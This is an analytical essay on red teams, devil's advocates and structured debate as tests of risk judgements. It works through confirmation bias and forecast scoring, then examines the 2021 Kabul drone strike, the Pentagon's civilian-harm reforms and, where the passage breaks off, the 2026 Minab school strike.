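# Red teams and structured debate as tests of risk judgements in human-machine teams

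## How opposition can test a judgement of risk

Structured opposition is the practice of giving someone the job of arguing against a judgement before an organisation acts on it. In 1587 the Catholic Church created a post for an officer who argued against candidates for sainthood. Armies and intelligence services now set up red teams to do similar work, and researchers have begun to have AI systems debate each other before human judges.

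Red teams and structured debate are meant to address a problem that arises wherever people watch for a danger. A team has to form a view of what it is seeing, and often has to act before anyone can learn whether that view is right. Meanwhile, it interprets new evidence through the view it already holds. A car that stops at four houses in a morning could be making deliveries, or its driver could be a bomber collecting accomplices. Watchers who already believe he is a bomber will count each stop as further evidence.

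### The team and its picture of the danger

A human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that depend on each other's work in a shared task. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, counts an AI system as a team member if it has its own role and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. Being a member does not make the system human-like or put it in charge. The committee prefers to compare these teams to people working with animals.

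This dependence makes errors hard to locate because, as the National Academies point out, a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. Their review describes a study in which a synthetic teammate worked with people to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate with its partners but did not anticipate what information they would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed the work on targets. The people gradually adopted the software's way of working, until coordination broke down across the team. Separate checks of the software's messages and the operators' skill might have missed the problem.

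A human-machine team can judge a danger by risk determination or by risk perception. A risk determination is an assessment made by a stated analytic procedure, such as an engineer's cost-benefit analysis. A risk perception is what people take a danger to be, based on partial evidence, emotion and prior belief. *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* (Lawless, 2022) applies the distinction to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, in which US forces mistook an aid worker's car for a car bomb and killed ten civilians. A determination that starts from misread video will be wrong however careful the arithmetic, and a frightened bystander's perception may be right. The advantage of a determination is that an outsider can check its steps and find the faulty one. Lawless goes further and holds that open debate is possibly the only way forward under uncertainty.

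People misjudge risk in fairly predictable ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes several. People take more chances when they see a choice as one between losses than when they see it as one between gains, even if the odds are the same. They also become less alarmed by familiar risks. Before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, earlier storms and repeated warnings had partly desensitised the authorities and the public.

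The most important failure here is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence as support for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes this from building a one-sided case on purpose, as a lawyer does. People with confirmation bias build one without noticing, even when they have no stake in the answer. In an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. A typical participant would guess "successive even numbers", test the guess with more successive even numbers, hear that they fitted, and take this as strong support. But if the rule is only that the numbers must increase, every such triplet fits, so no number of these tests can expose the mistake. Trying 3-5-7 would expose it,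 because that triplet fits the rule but not the guess.

Nickerson also reports a finding that suggests the proposed remedy could work. People who give reasons only for their own side of a question can often give reasons for the other side when an experimenter asks, so they could have found those reasons earlier but did not look for them.

Groups add a pressure to agree. In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis introduced the word groupthink for when close-knit groups seek agreement in a way that suppresses criticism and ends in bad decisions. One of his examples was the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The evidence for his full theory is thin. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, counted hundreds of publications that cite the theory but only tens that test it. Aldag (2022), a long-standing critic, cites in *Groupthink* an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's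 predictions. Two held up, and seven relationships were significantly opposite to those predicted.

The narrower idea that people conform is older than Janis's theory and better supported. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, as the UK Ministry of Defence summarises them, participants had to say which of three lines matched another, in a group whose other members had been told to give wrong answers. Three-quarters of the participants agreed with a wrong answer at least once in twelve trials, though the right answer was usually obvious. Even if the rest of Janis's theory is wrong, an appointed objector could plausibly relieve this kind of pressure, because nobody else has to be the first to disagree.

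### Who objects, and who decides

The term "red team" has several meanings, some of which refer to activities other than testing a judgement. Longbine (2008), a US Army officer, found in his monograph *Red Teaming* that people used the term for playing an enemy, for probing a system's weak points, and for analysis that improves intelligence estimates. In commercial security, The Cyber Scheme (2026) defines red teaming as mimicking an attack, while trying to evade detection, to test an organisation's defences. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a separate term, "red cell", for a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another key player.

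For risk judgements, a red team is a group that looks for what is wrong with a plan or judgement and is independent of the people who made it. A red cell would work out what the man in the car will do next if he is a bomber, whereas a red team would examine the reasons for thinking he is one.

Outsiders have no stake in the plan, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners may resent them or dismiss them as inexpert, and that an unscrupulous superior may use them for a "hatchet job". They also take time to assemble. The 2021 edition of the handbook therefore concentrates on quick techniques that a team can apply to its own thinking. These techniques suit a team in a hurry, but they rely on the people who hold a mistaken view to find the mistake.

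Other forms of opposition differ in what the objector believes and in what happens to the objection. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option, whatever he or she believes. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Dialectical inquiry sets a plan against a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. In a structured debate, opposing sides argue under set rules, and a judge or a vote decides. Checks and balances divide authority so that one body can examine, delay or block another's decision.

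| Form | Who objects | Do they believe the objection? | Do they offer an alternative? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | An independent group | Usually, as a finding of its review | Sometimes | The original decision-maker |
| Devil's advocate | A person with that role | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | The team or its leader |
| Authentic dissent | Anyone who disagrees | Yes | Sometimes | The team or its leader |
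| Dialectical inquiry | The makers of a counter-plan | Not necessarily | Yes, a complete one | The team or its leader |
| Structured debate | One side against another | Not necessarily | Usually, the rival answer | A judge or a vote |
| Checks and balances | A separate body | Usually | Not necessarily | Both bodies, since one can stop the other |

Because of confirmation bias, it matters whether an objector offers an alternative explanation. Nickerson observes that someone who considers only one explanation has no other for the evidence to support. A devil's advocate who says "he may not be a bomber" leaves the team with that one explanation and a doubt about it. A counter-plan that treats the driver as an aid worker on his rounds gives the team a second explanation, and the team can then ask which one better predicts each stop.

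In a structured debate, each side argues its own case as hard as it can, as a lawyer would, and a judge who has not had to defend either side weighs the arguments. To find out what the second debater adds, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong.

Most of these arrangements only produce advice, which a commander in a hurry can ignore. Checks and balances are the exception because they give a body the power to block mistaken decisions, but that body can also block sound ones.

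### When an objection carries information

Suppose that a team has judged a vehicle to be hostile, and that past experience puts the chance of its being civilian at 10%. Reviewers then look at the case. They are imperfect: they object to 70% of targets that are really civilian, and also to 20% of those that are really hostile. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

Among 1,000 such vehicles, 100 are civilian and 900 are hostile. The reviewers object to 70 of the civilian vehicles and 180 of the hostile ones. So 70 of the 250 vehicles that draw an objection are civilian, as are 30 of the 750 that don't. An objection therefore raises the chance that a target is civilian from 10% to 28%, and silence lowers it to 4%.

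The likelihood ratio determines how much an objection changes the odds. Nickerson defines it as the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here it is 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5, so an objection multiplies the initial odds of a civilian target, 1 to 9, by 3.5. Psychologists call an observation diagnostic to the extent that this ratio differs from 1.

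If a reviewer always objects, the likelihood ratio of his objection is exactly 1. He objects to all 100 civilian vehicles and all 900 hostile ones, so the chance that a vehicle is civilian stays at 10%. A devil's advocate is in roughly this position, because his job is to object whatever the case. His objection alone gives the team no information, but the content of his argument can. If he points out that the car is registered to an aid agency, the team can check the registration, and that fact has its own likelihood ratio no matter who raised it. A team that has stopped listening will not check. *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* (Claver) describes an office that does this work permanently and warns of "contrarian fatigue".

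A reviewer who never objects is just as uninformative, and probably more dangerous. His silence also leaves the chance at 10%, but a team that mistakes him for a real critic will believe it has fallen to 4%. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that devil's advocacy done only for show can increase confidence in a plan, because the plan appears to have passed a test.

The same arithmetic shows the value of independence. Suppose the reviewers absorb the team's view before they start, and so object to only 25% of civilian targets but still to 20% of hostile ones. An objection then raises the chance that the target is civilian to about 12%, and silence lowers it to about 9%, so the organisation learns almost nothing from the review.

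Even the good reviewers in the first example are wrong more often than right when they object, since 180 of their 250 objections concern hostile vehicles. An objection therefore means a 28% chance that the strike would kill civilians. Whether that should stop the strike depends on how the harm of a wrong strike compares with the harm of holding fire. An objection will change the decision of a team that holds fire when the risk is above 20%, but not that of a team with a 50% threshold, unless the objectors also bring facts.

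### Measuring whether judgements improve

In this example, accuracy, the share of judgements that prove right, does not reflect the reviewers' contribution at all. "Hostile" remains the likelier answer whether or not they object, so a team that always gives the likelier answer is right 90% of the time with or without them.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves right. If a well-calibrated team makes a hundred judgements with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example with 64 forecasts. Eight put the chance of an event at zero, but the event happened in two of those cases, so the forecaster was too sure. Good calibration is not enough, however, because a team can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one vehicle from another, for example by giving every vehicle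 a 10% chance of being civilian when 10% of them are.

The Brier score takes account of both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

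score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a team puts the chance of a threat at 90% and the threat proves absent, the score is 0.9², or 0.81. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36. Had the threat been real, the 90% forecast would have done better, scoring 0.01 against 0.16. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures.

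Scoring forecasts by their squared error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a threat is 60% likely. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and exaggerating to 90% gives a worse score of 0.33. If the score were the absolute error instead, reporting 60% would give 0.48 on average and reporting 100% would give only 0.40, so the rule would push forecasters to extremes, as Kolassa notes.

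The score shows a benefit from the reviewers that accuracy missed. A team that says 10% for every vehicle has an average score of 0.090. If it says 28% after an objection and 4% after silence, the average falls to about 0.079. Kolassa's breakdown of the score has three parts, which measure miscalibration, how well the forecasts distinguish one case from another, and how hard the problem was. The team was well calibrated before and after, and the problem did not get easier, so the whole improvement comes from telling cases apart better. It is too small to detect in a handful of decisions.

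The outcome of a single decision is weak evidence of how well it was made, although people find this hard to accept. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, together with their outcomes. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

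The likelihood ratio shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a careful procedure leads to the right decision 95% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. A success is only slightly more likely under the careful procedure, so an observer who began 50% confident that a team had used it should be 51% confident after seeing one success. A failure is more informative because it is twice as likely under the careless procedure, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance that the team was careful.

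Much of the traditional case for red teams rests on examples whose outcomes were already known. Longbine supports it with two successful campaigns, William Slim's in Burma in 1945 and T. E. Lawrence's part in the Arab Revolt, and one failure, the Iraq war. But he knew how each had turned out before he looked for red-team thinking in it, and he did not include commanders who thought the same way and lost. A fairer test would compare many judgements of the same kind, some made with opposition and some without, and record the probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes.

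## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and the red teams it led to

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family courtyard in Kabul. The missile killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike, suggested assigning someone on the strike team to question the team's interpretation of the evidence. A year after the strike, the Department of Defense adopted red teams as part of a plan to prevent similar mistakes. By the end of 2025 the Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors.

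The military's published timeline of what its drones recorded that day makes it possible to work out when someone could have objected and what they would have needed to know. But one strike with a known outcome cannot show that a red team would have led to a better decision.

### Eight hours of watching a car

The US carried out the strike in the last days of its withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US troops and some 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where American forces were evacuating people after the Taliban takeover. More attacks seemed imminent. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that the troops had pulled back inside the airport and so could no longer gather information on the ground outside.

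General Kenneth McKenzie, whose headquarters ran US operations in Afghanistan, described the day's events in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats reached the commanders at the airport and the strike cell, the group that tracked targets and prepared attacks. Some matched drone surveillance of Kabul and some conflicted with it. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in the intelligence. Other intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, so as many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones were watching it on the morning of 29 August.

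At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up there. The strike cell picked the car out because of this visit and followed it until 4:53 in the afternoon. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* explain how analysts understood what Ahmadi did. Together with McKenzie's times, they give this picture of the day:

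| Time | What the drones showed | How it looked to the strike cell | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | The car stopped at the compound, and the men in it received a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K site; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss |
| 9:35 am | Three men entered a building | The cell did not know what the building was | They had arrived at the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International |
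| 11:19 am | The men unloaded bags and jugs | At about this time, a report came in that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | They were still at the aid office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Several men loaded the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| 4:51 pm | The car backed into a courtyard, and a man walked up to it | A bomber within easy reach of the airport, with an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home, and the man was his cousin |

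The first mistake was about the compound where Ahmadi picked up the laptop. A New York Times investigation identified it as his boss's home. McKenzie still maintained on 17 September that ISIS-K had used the compound, and that militants had fired rockets from it the day after the strike. Just Security cites later Times reporting that suggests the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. Said thought that the intelligence was probably sound and that the failure was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house".

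The later signs were weak, and they seemed strong only because of the first one. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and people in a city with an erratic water supply carry jugs. As an invented example, suppose that analysts noticed five such acts and judged each to be three times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker, a likelihood ratio of 3. Treated as separate pieces of evidence, the five acts would multiply the odds that they were watching a bomber by 3⁵, or 243. If each act was really only 1.2 times as likely from a bomber, the acts should have multiplied the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Modest exaggerations compound, so eight hours of surveillance could make the cell far more certain even if it provided little evidence.

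McKenzie cited those eight hours as a sign of care. "This was not a rushed strike," he said, because the cell had followed the car all day and compared what it saw with all the available intelligence. But watching longer helps only if the watchers are willing to treat something they see as evidence against their belief. The volume of intelligence made this less likely, because analysts with more than 60 reports had a good chance of finding one that fitted almost any busy car. The report about a man dropping off supplies, for example, seemed to fit Ahmadi at 11:19.

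The equipment worked. The drones kept the car in view all day, and the missile's fuse was designed to limit the harm around the car by delaying the explosion until the missile was inside it. People interpreted the footage, which showed a man carrying a jug but not what was in it. They also missed a child whom Said's investigators later found in the footage from two minutes before the launch, though Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The strike cell had reported only two men, but according to Just Security, Said later told the New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before the launch.

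The people who might have corrected the mistake were in different places. The strike cell was in Qatar. General Chris Donahue, who approved the strike, commanded the ground forces at Kabul airport, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The teams supporting the drones could give the cell further context only through a secure chat. CNN and the New York Times reported that CIA analysts had seen indications of children, but these analysts were also elsewhere, and their warning did not reach the operators in time. This was a human-machine team in the National Academies' sense, and much of its failure was in communication between its members.

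### From "righteous strike" to "tragic mistake"

The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children aged 10 to 20, his cousin Naser, and five other children aged two to seven. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* names them all.

Officials defended the strike for more than two weeks. On the first day, one said that initial reports indicated no civilian casualties, according to The War Zone's *American drone strike hits suicide attackers targeting Kabul airport*. About six hours after the strike, by McKenzie's account, Central Command acknowledged that civilian casualties were possible. Its analysts had reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that it had killed at least three children. These assessments became public only when the New York Times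 obtained parts of Central Command's investigation, which Common Dreams quotes. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the family, said the investigation made clear that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

The day after the strike, relatives and witnesses told the New York Times that ten people were dead. The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, replied that the department was "not in a position to dispute it", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon investigating reports of 10 civilians killed in U.S. drone strike* (2021). But the Pentagon insisted that it had hit an ISIS-K threat, citing large secondary explosions as a sign that the car had been carrying explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs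 of Staff, called it "a righteous strike", as reported in CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Kirby was still defending the strike on 13 September, according to Good Morning America's *US military investigating Kabul drone strike*.

McKenzie withdrew the defence on 17 September and called the strike "a tragic mistake". He now thought the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. Within days of the strike, civilian explosives experts had told the Washington Post and the New York Times that the scene showed only one significant explosion, the missile's. Nearby trees had kept some leaves and the surrounding buildings were intact.

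The officials had made the same mistake with the fireball as the cell had with the jugs. A fireball is likely if a car is full of explosives, but it is also likely if a missile hits a courtyard with a gas tank in it. Reporters sorted this out. They had no special training in cognitive bias, but they had no strike of their own to defend, and they had evidence that the strike cell lacked, including security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day and interviews with people who knew him.

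### Said's inquiry

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second review by investigators outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. The Air Force's inspector general, Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. He reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier reviews. His full report is secret, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page fact sheet, gives the main conclusions. He concluded that execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, had led to the deaths. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He recommended no discipline, but left that decision to commanders.

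Said tried to judge the strike by what the cell knew at the time, which is the right way to avoid outcome bias. He told reporters, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks" (Lambert, 2021, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*), whereas the cell had hours. He thought the cell's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable", and he accepted that the same intelligence had an innocent reading. If both readings were reasonable, the cell failed by acting on one without testing the other, and it did not need extra weeks to see that there were two.

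Press accounts and the official fact sheet differ on whether Said recommended a red team. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), an Associated Press report, says that he recommended placing people with a strike team to question its conclusions. CBS News also lists a red team among the recommendations and says it would play devil's advocate on the intelligence. The fact sheet does not list one. Its three recommendations are procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians.

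The red team was probably Said's example of how to carry out the first of these. In the remarks Army Times quotes, he brings up confirmation bias while describing somebody in the strike cell who would say that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign". But the fact sheet introduces its list with the word "including", so the classified report may contain a separate item on red teams.

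Said confined his recommendations to defensive strikes under time pressure in cities. He did not think the lessons of Kabul applied to typical counterterrorism strikes, in which analysts spend days or longer building up a "pattern of life" for the target. A former government official writing for Just Security disagreed, arguing that the cell had used methods the military had refined over many years. If those methods could lead the cell to mistake water for explosives in Kabul, they could lead to similar mistakes in remote places where no newspaper would check. The writer also found it hard to understand why something as basic as red-teaming was not already in place, and raised the possibility of an independent oversight board, which would be closer to checks and balances than to a red team.

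### From a recommendation to a school

In January 2022 the Secretary of Defense ordered a department-wide plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan was published that August with 11 objectives and 133 actions, and drew on nine earlier studies, including work by the Air Force inspector general's office. Its fifth objective was to reduce mistaken identification of targets and the cognitive biases that contribute to it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) has evaluated how far the department carried out the plan. Ten of the fifth objective's eleven actions were due by the end of September 2023.

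Under the plan, independent red teams were to help planners and operators avoid misidentifying targets. They were supposed to work continuously, and at times their work would form a deliberate step in the targeting cycle. The continuous role does not fit well with the military's joint intelligence doctrine, which defines a red team as an "ad hoc" element with an independent capability to explore alternatives, including from the perspective of adversaries. An ad hoc team might not exist on the day that a strike cell needs one. The definition also covers the work of a red cell, which plays the adversary, and someone playing the bomber in Kabul would probably have made the strike cell more alarmed.

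Another action called for standard terms to express degrees of certainty. The strike cell had worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty", while many other strikes required "near certainty". The Inspector General found that the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, had spread standard terms through joint doctrine, which is only advisory. The Joint Staff also had not set the level of confidence in the intelligence that a commander needs before treating a target as identified. It replied that the action had never asked for this. The gap matters for red teams because, unless a cell states its confidence on a common scale, nobody can check its calibration or measure how much an objection changed its confidence.

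In December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17, a standing policy on civilian harm that federal law required. The instruction assigns responsibilities, but carrying them out depended on staff and tools that the plan was still meant to provide.

For a while the work went ahead. The Army reopened its red-team school and ran the first new course from 28 August to 6 October 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals and deployment preparation. In February 2025 the Inspector General's evaluators rated the fifth objective "partially complete", meaning that 10% to 50% of its actions were complete or mostly complete.

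That same month the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the Secretary of the Army proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre that supported the work. The Army also proposed scrapping both the plan and the instruction. By April 2026 the department's head had still not announced a decision, but many of its components had acted without one. Army officials told the evaluators that they had halted all their activities under the plan, including funding for red-team instructors. In July 2025 the evaluators changed the objective's rating to "at risk". In their final report in May 2026, they found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline.

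The Inspector General's report says that the loss of contract funding threatened the school's future. In a reply dated January 2026 and printed in the same report, the Joint Staff said that the Army's training command had "divested" its red-team training because the courses fell below the threshold for funding. The Joint Staff and the civilian protection centre had begun talks with the Center for Advanced Red Teaming at the University at Albany about other ways to train the military's regional and functional commands. So the Army had already given up the training, with no replacement beyond these talks, when a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026.

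### How the Army lost its first red-team school

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) traces the Army's earlier red teams to planning failures in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when commanders overestimated the Iraqi security forces and underestimated sectarian violence. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. Within ten years many of the large US commands had adopted similar methods, and joint doctrine later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review. Support then faded, and many commands kept groups that played the enemy but gave up those that questioned the command's own reasoning. The school closed in 2021, the year of the Kabul strike.

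Gerber, a researcher at RAND, served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of Central Command, which later carried out the Kabul strike. In 2013 the command's plans were based on the assumptions that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged that the team might be right but did little in response. They had no process for writing a contingency plan without an order, and they were not required to show decision-makers the alternatives. A more complicated plan would also have meant more work for them.

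The red team was right on both points. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, which is why American troops were crowded into its airport, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. However, Gerber chose these examples after the events and does not say how many of the team's challenges were wrong. The examples are better evidence of what happens to a red team's objections than of how often they are right, and even correct objections change nothing if they reach only the planners.

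Gerber discusses several reasons why planners resist red teams, including delay. A staff with a deadline may feel it has no time to reopen its assumptions. She answers that a false assumption will come to light anyway, and that discovering it during a war wastes months or years. Her answer is persuasive for plans with shaky assumptions, but less so for the many plans that would have passed the review, since the review delays them and provides only reassurance.

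Planners also worry that constant challenge will damage cooperation. Gerber replies that a red team's job is to test the logic of a plan, not to second-guess the planners or their commander. She accepts that this still causes friction, writing that "irritation was the point", and recalls watching commanders and planners struggle with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised that it was valid.

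The complaint that red teams find problems and nothing changes is the hardest to dismiss, because it matches her own experience. She blames the system around the red team, and borrows a remedy from the intelligence agencies. Since 2015, their standards have required analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and explain why they set those alternatives aside. She wants commanders to receive a red team's findings routinely, and planners to record why they reject any of them. Commanders would still make the decision, but objections would be harder to ignore, and others could later compare the record with events.

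Gerber argues that wargames can't replace red teams, as some planners say they can, because a wargame tests a plan against an enemy's moves. A plan can do well in one even if it rests on a false belief about an ally or its own side's supplies. The Kabul strike cell made a similar mistake when it thought hard about what ISIS-K might do but was wrong about who was in the car.

Gerber would keep permanent red teams only where planning is continuous and the stakes are high. She would give all planners some training, perhaps as little as two hours at the start, and have them check their core assumptions whenever they revise a plan. A forecast suggesting that an ally's forces were weakening, for example, could prompt an extra check.

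### Whether a red team could have worked in eight hours

These proposals suit war plans, which staffs revise over months. The strike cell had one day and was following several threats at once. But the car reached the aid office more than seven hours before the strike, so a red team could have used that time to ask what the building was.

The answer would have been much more useful than a general warning about bias, because an aid worker has much more reason than a bomber to spend his day at an aid office. But the red team would have needed someone who could supply it. Just Security observes that after twenty years in Kabul, the military either had no full list of such places or had not put it into a system for preventing strikes on them. With no troops in the city to go and look, a red team could have asked the right question and still had no answer before the car reached its last stop.

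An objector could also have asked what the driver would do next if he were innocent. A man at work might drive his colleagues home and then go home himself. Between 4:11 and 4:39, Ahmadi dropped off his three passengers one by one. A bomber on his way to the airport might also do this so that his accomplices could escape, but it fits a commute at least as well. The strike cell might have noticed this if it had written down both predictions at noon, but with only one explanation it had no reason to see the drop-offs as anything but further steps in the plot.

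The presence of children was a different problem because the evidence came so late. The car backed into the courtyard at 4:51 and the missile struck at 4:53, which was too little time for any group to hold a discussion. The only person who could have helped was someone already watching the video for civilians, with the authority to stop the launch or a direct line to someone who had it. That role is closer to Said's recommendation on checking for civilians than to a red team.

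It is also unclear where the red team should sit. Said imagined a reviewer inside the strike cell, who could speak up at once. But that reviewer would hear the same alarming reports all day and might come to share the cell's belief, leaving almost nothing to add. A reviewer in another building could stay sceptical more easily, but would depend on the kind of link that failed to deliver the CIA's warning. One compromise would be to keep the reviewer outside the cell, with the raw video but not the cell's interpretation of it, and a voice line to the commander. Neither Said's published recommendations nor the Inspector General's account of the plan goes into this much detail.

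Any delay was risky, because a real bomber might have reached the airport in minutes, and the attack three days earlier had shown the harm a bomber could do. But following the wrong car was also dangerous for the troops. The military never found the Corolla that its intelligence described. McKenzie said that the cell had followed no other vehicle or group so closely, because it had limited resources and thought this was a good lead. If there was a bomber in Kabul that day, the drones were watching the wrong car, and a successful objection at noon could have freed some of them to look for the right one.

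Said was cautious about what would have helped. A defence official familiar with his report told the Associated Press that better communication between decision-makers and their support staff might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. In public Said was more hopeful, saying his recommended measures would "go a long way" towards reducing the risk of a repeat, though he had no trial or set of comparable strikes to base this on.

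In May 2023 a US strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer. According to Airwars, an official later admitted that the military was "no longer confident" it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. The strike shows that misidentification was still a problem nine months after the plan appeared. It provides almost no evidence about whether red teams reduce misidentification, because the reopened school's first course was still a few months away.

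To find that out, the military would have to record how confident each strike cell was before a review, whether the red team objected and why, what the commander then did, and who was actually at the target. It would also need these records for strikes that commanders called off, since a red team that blocks sound strikes also does harm. The Inspector General's ratings instead measure whether offices completed their assigned actions. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials working on the plan did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended that the department set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the department did not agree.

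## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of that base. US target data still listed the school as a military site.

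The failure differed from the one in Kabul, where the strike cell seems to have worked with a single explanation all day. If the leaks about Minab are right, a US analyst had noticed years earlier that the building had become a school, and software had flagged to the people preparing targets that some of their intelligence was old. In that case, people in the military had already raised the objection that a red team might have raised, but the decision-makers either never heard it or went ahead anyway.

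### The dead and the missing report

The missiles struck less than two hours after the war began. The school was closing, and parents were on their way to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, quotes the doctor and has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

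The Associated Press gives Airwars' full range as 157 to 168 deaths, in a passage quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier official toll of 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. The prosecutor's count and Airwars' minimum, the two counts based on identifying individuals, therefore almost agree.

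The US government has said little in public. By June it had not admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base. On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the military investigation, reported its preliminary conclusion that the United States had hit the school by mistake. President Trump had blamed Iran a few days earlier, and then said he would accept the investigators' findings.

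The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to the television station KEYT, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026, whereas it released a one-page summary within months of the Kabul strike.

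No official public finding on the cause exists, so every account of it rests on leaks or on inference from images.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The leaks reached several news organisations, including The New York Times, which had the preliminary findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises what the Los Angeles Times learned about the databases, and The New Arab relays what CNN learned about the warnings. Bloomberg published an investigation in September. Erfan (2026) describes it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. AI gets more of the blame in the headline than in the findings the article relays.

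| When | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence went up between the building and the base, and the school gained its own entrances | Inference from satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded the changes in a tool with no link to the official target database | Leaks, via The Decoder and Erfan |
| Dates not public | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry | Leak, via The Decoder |
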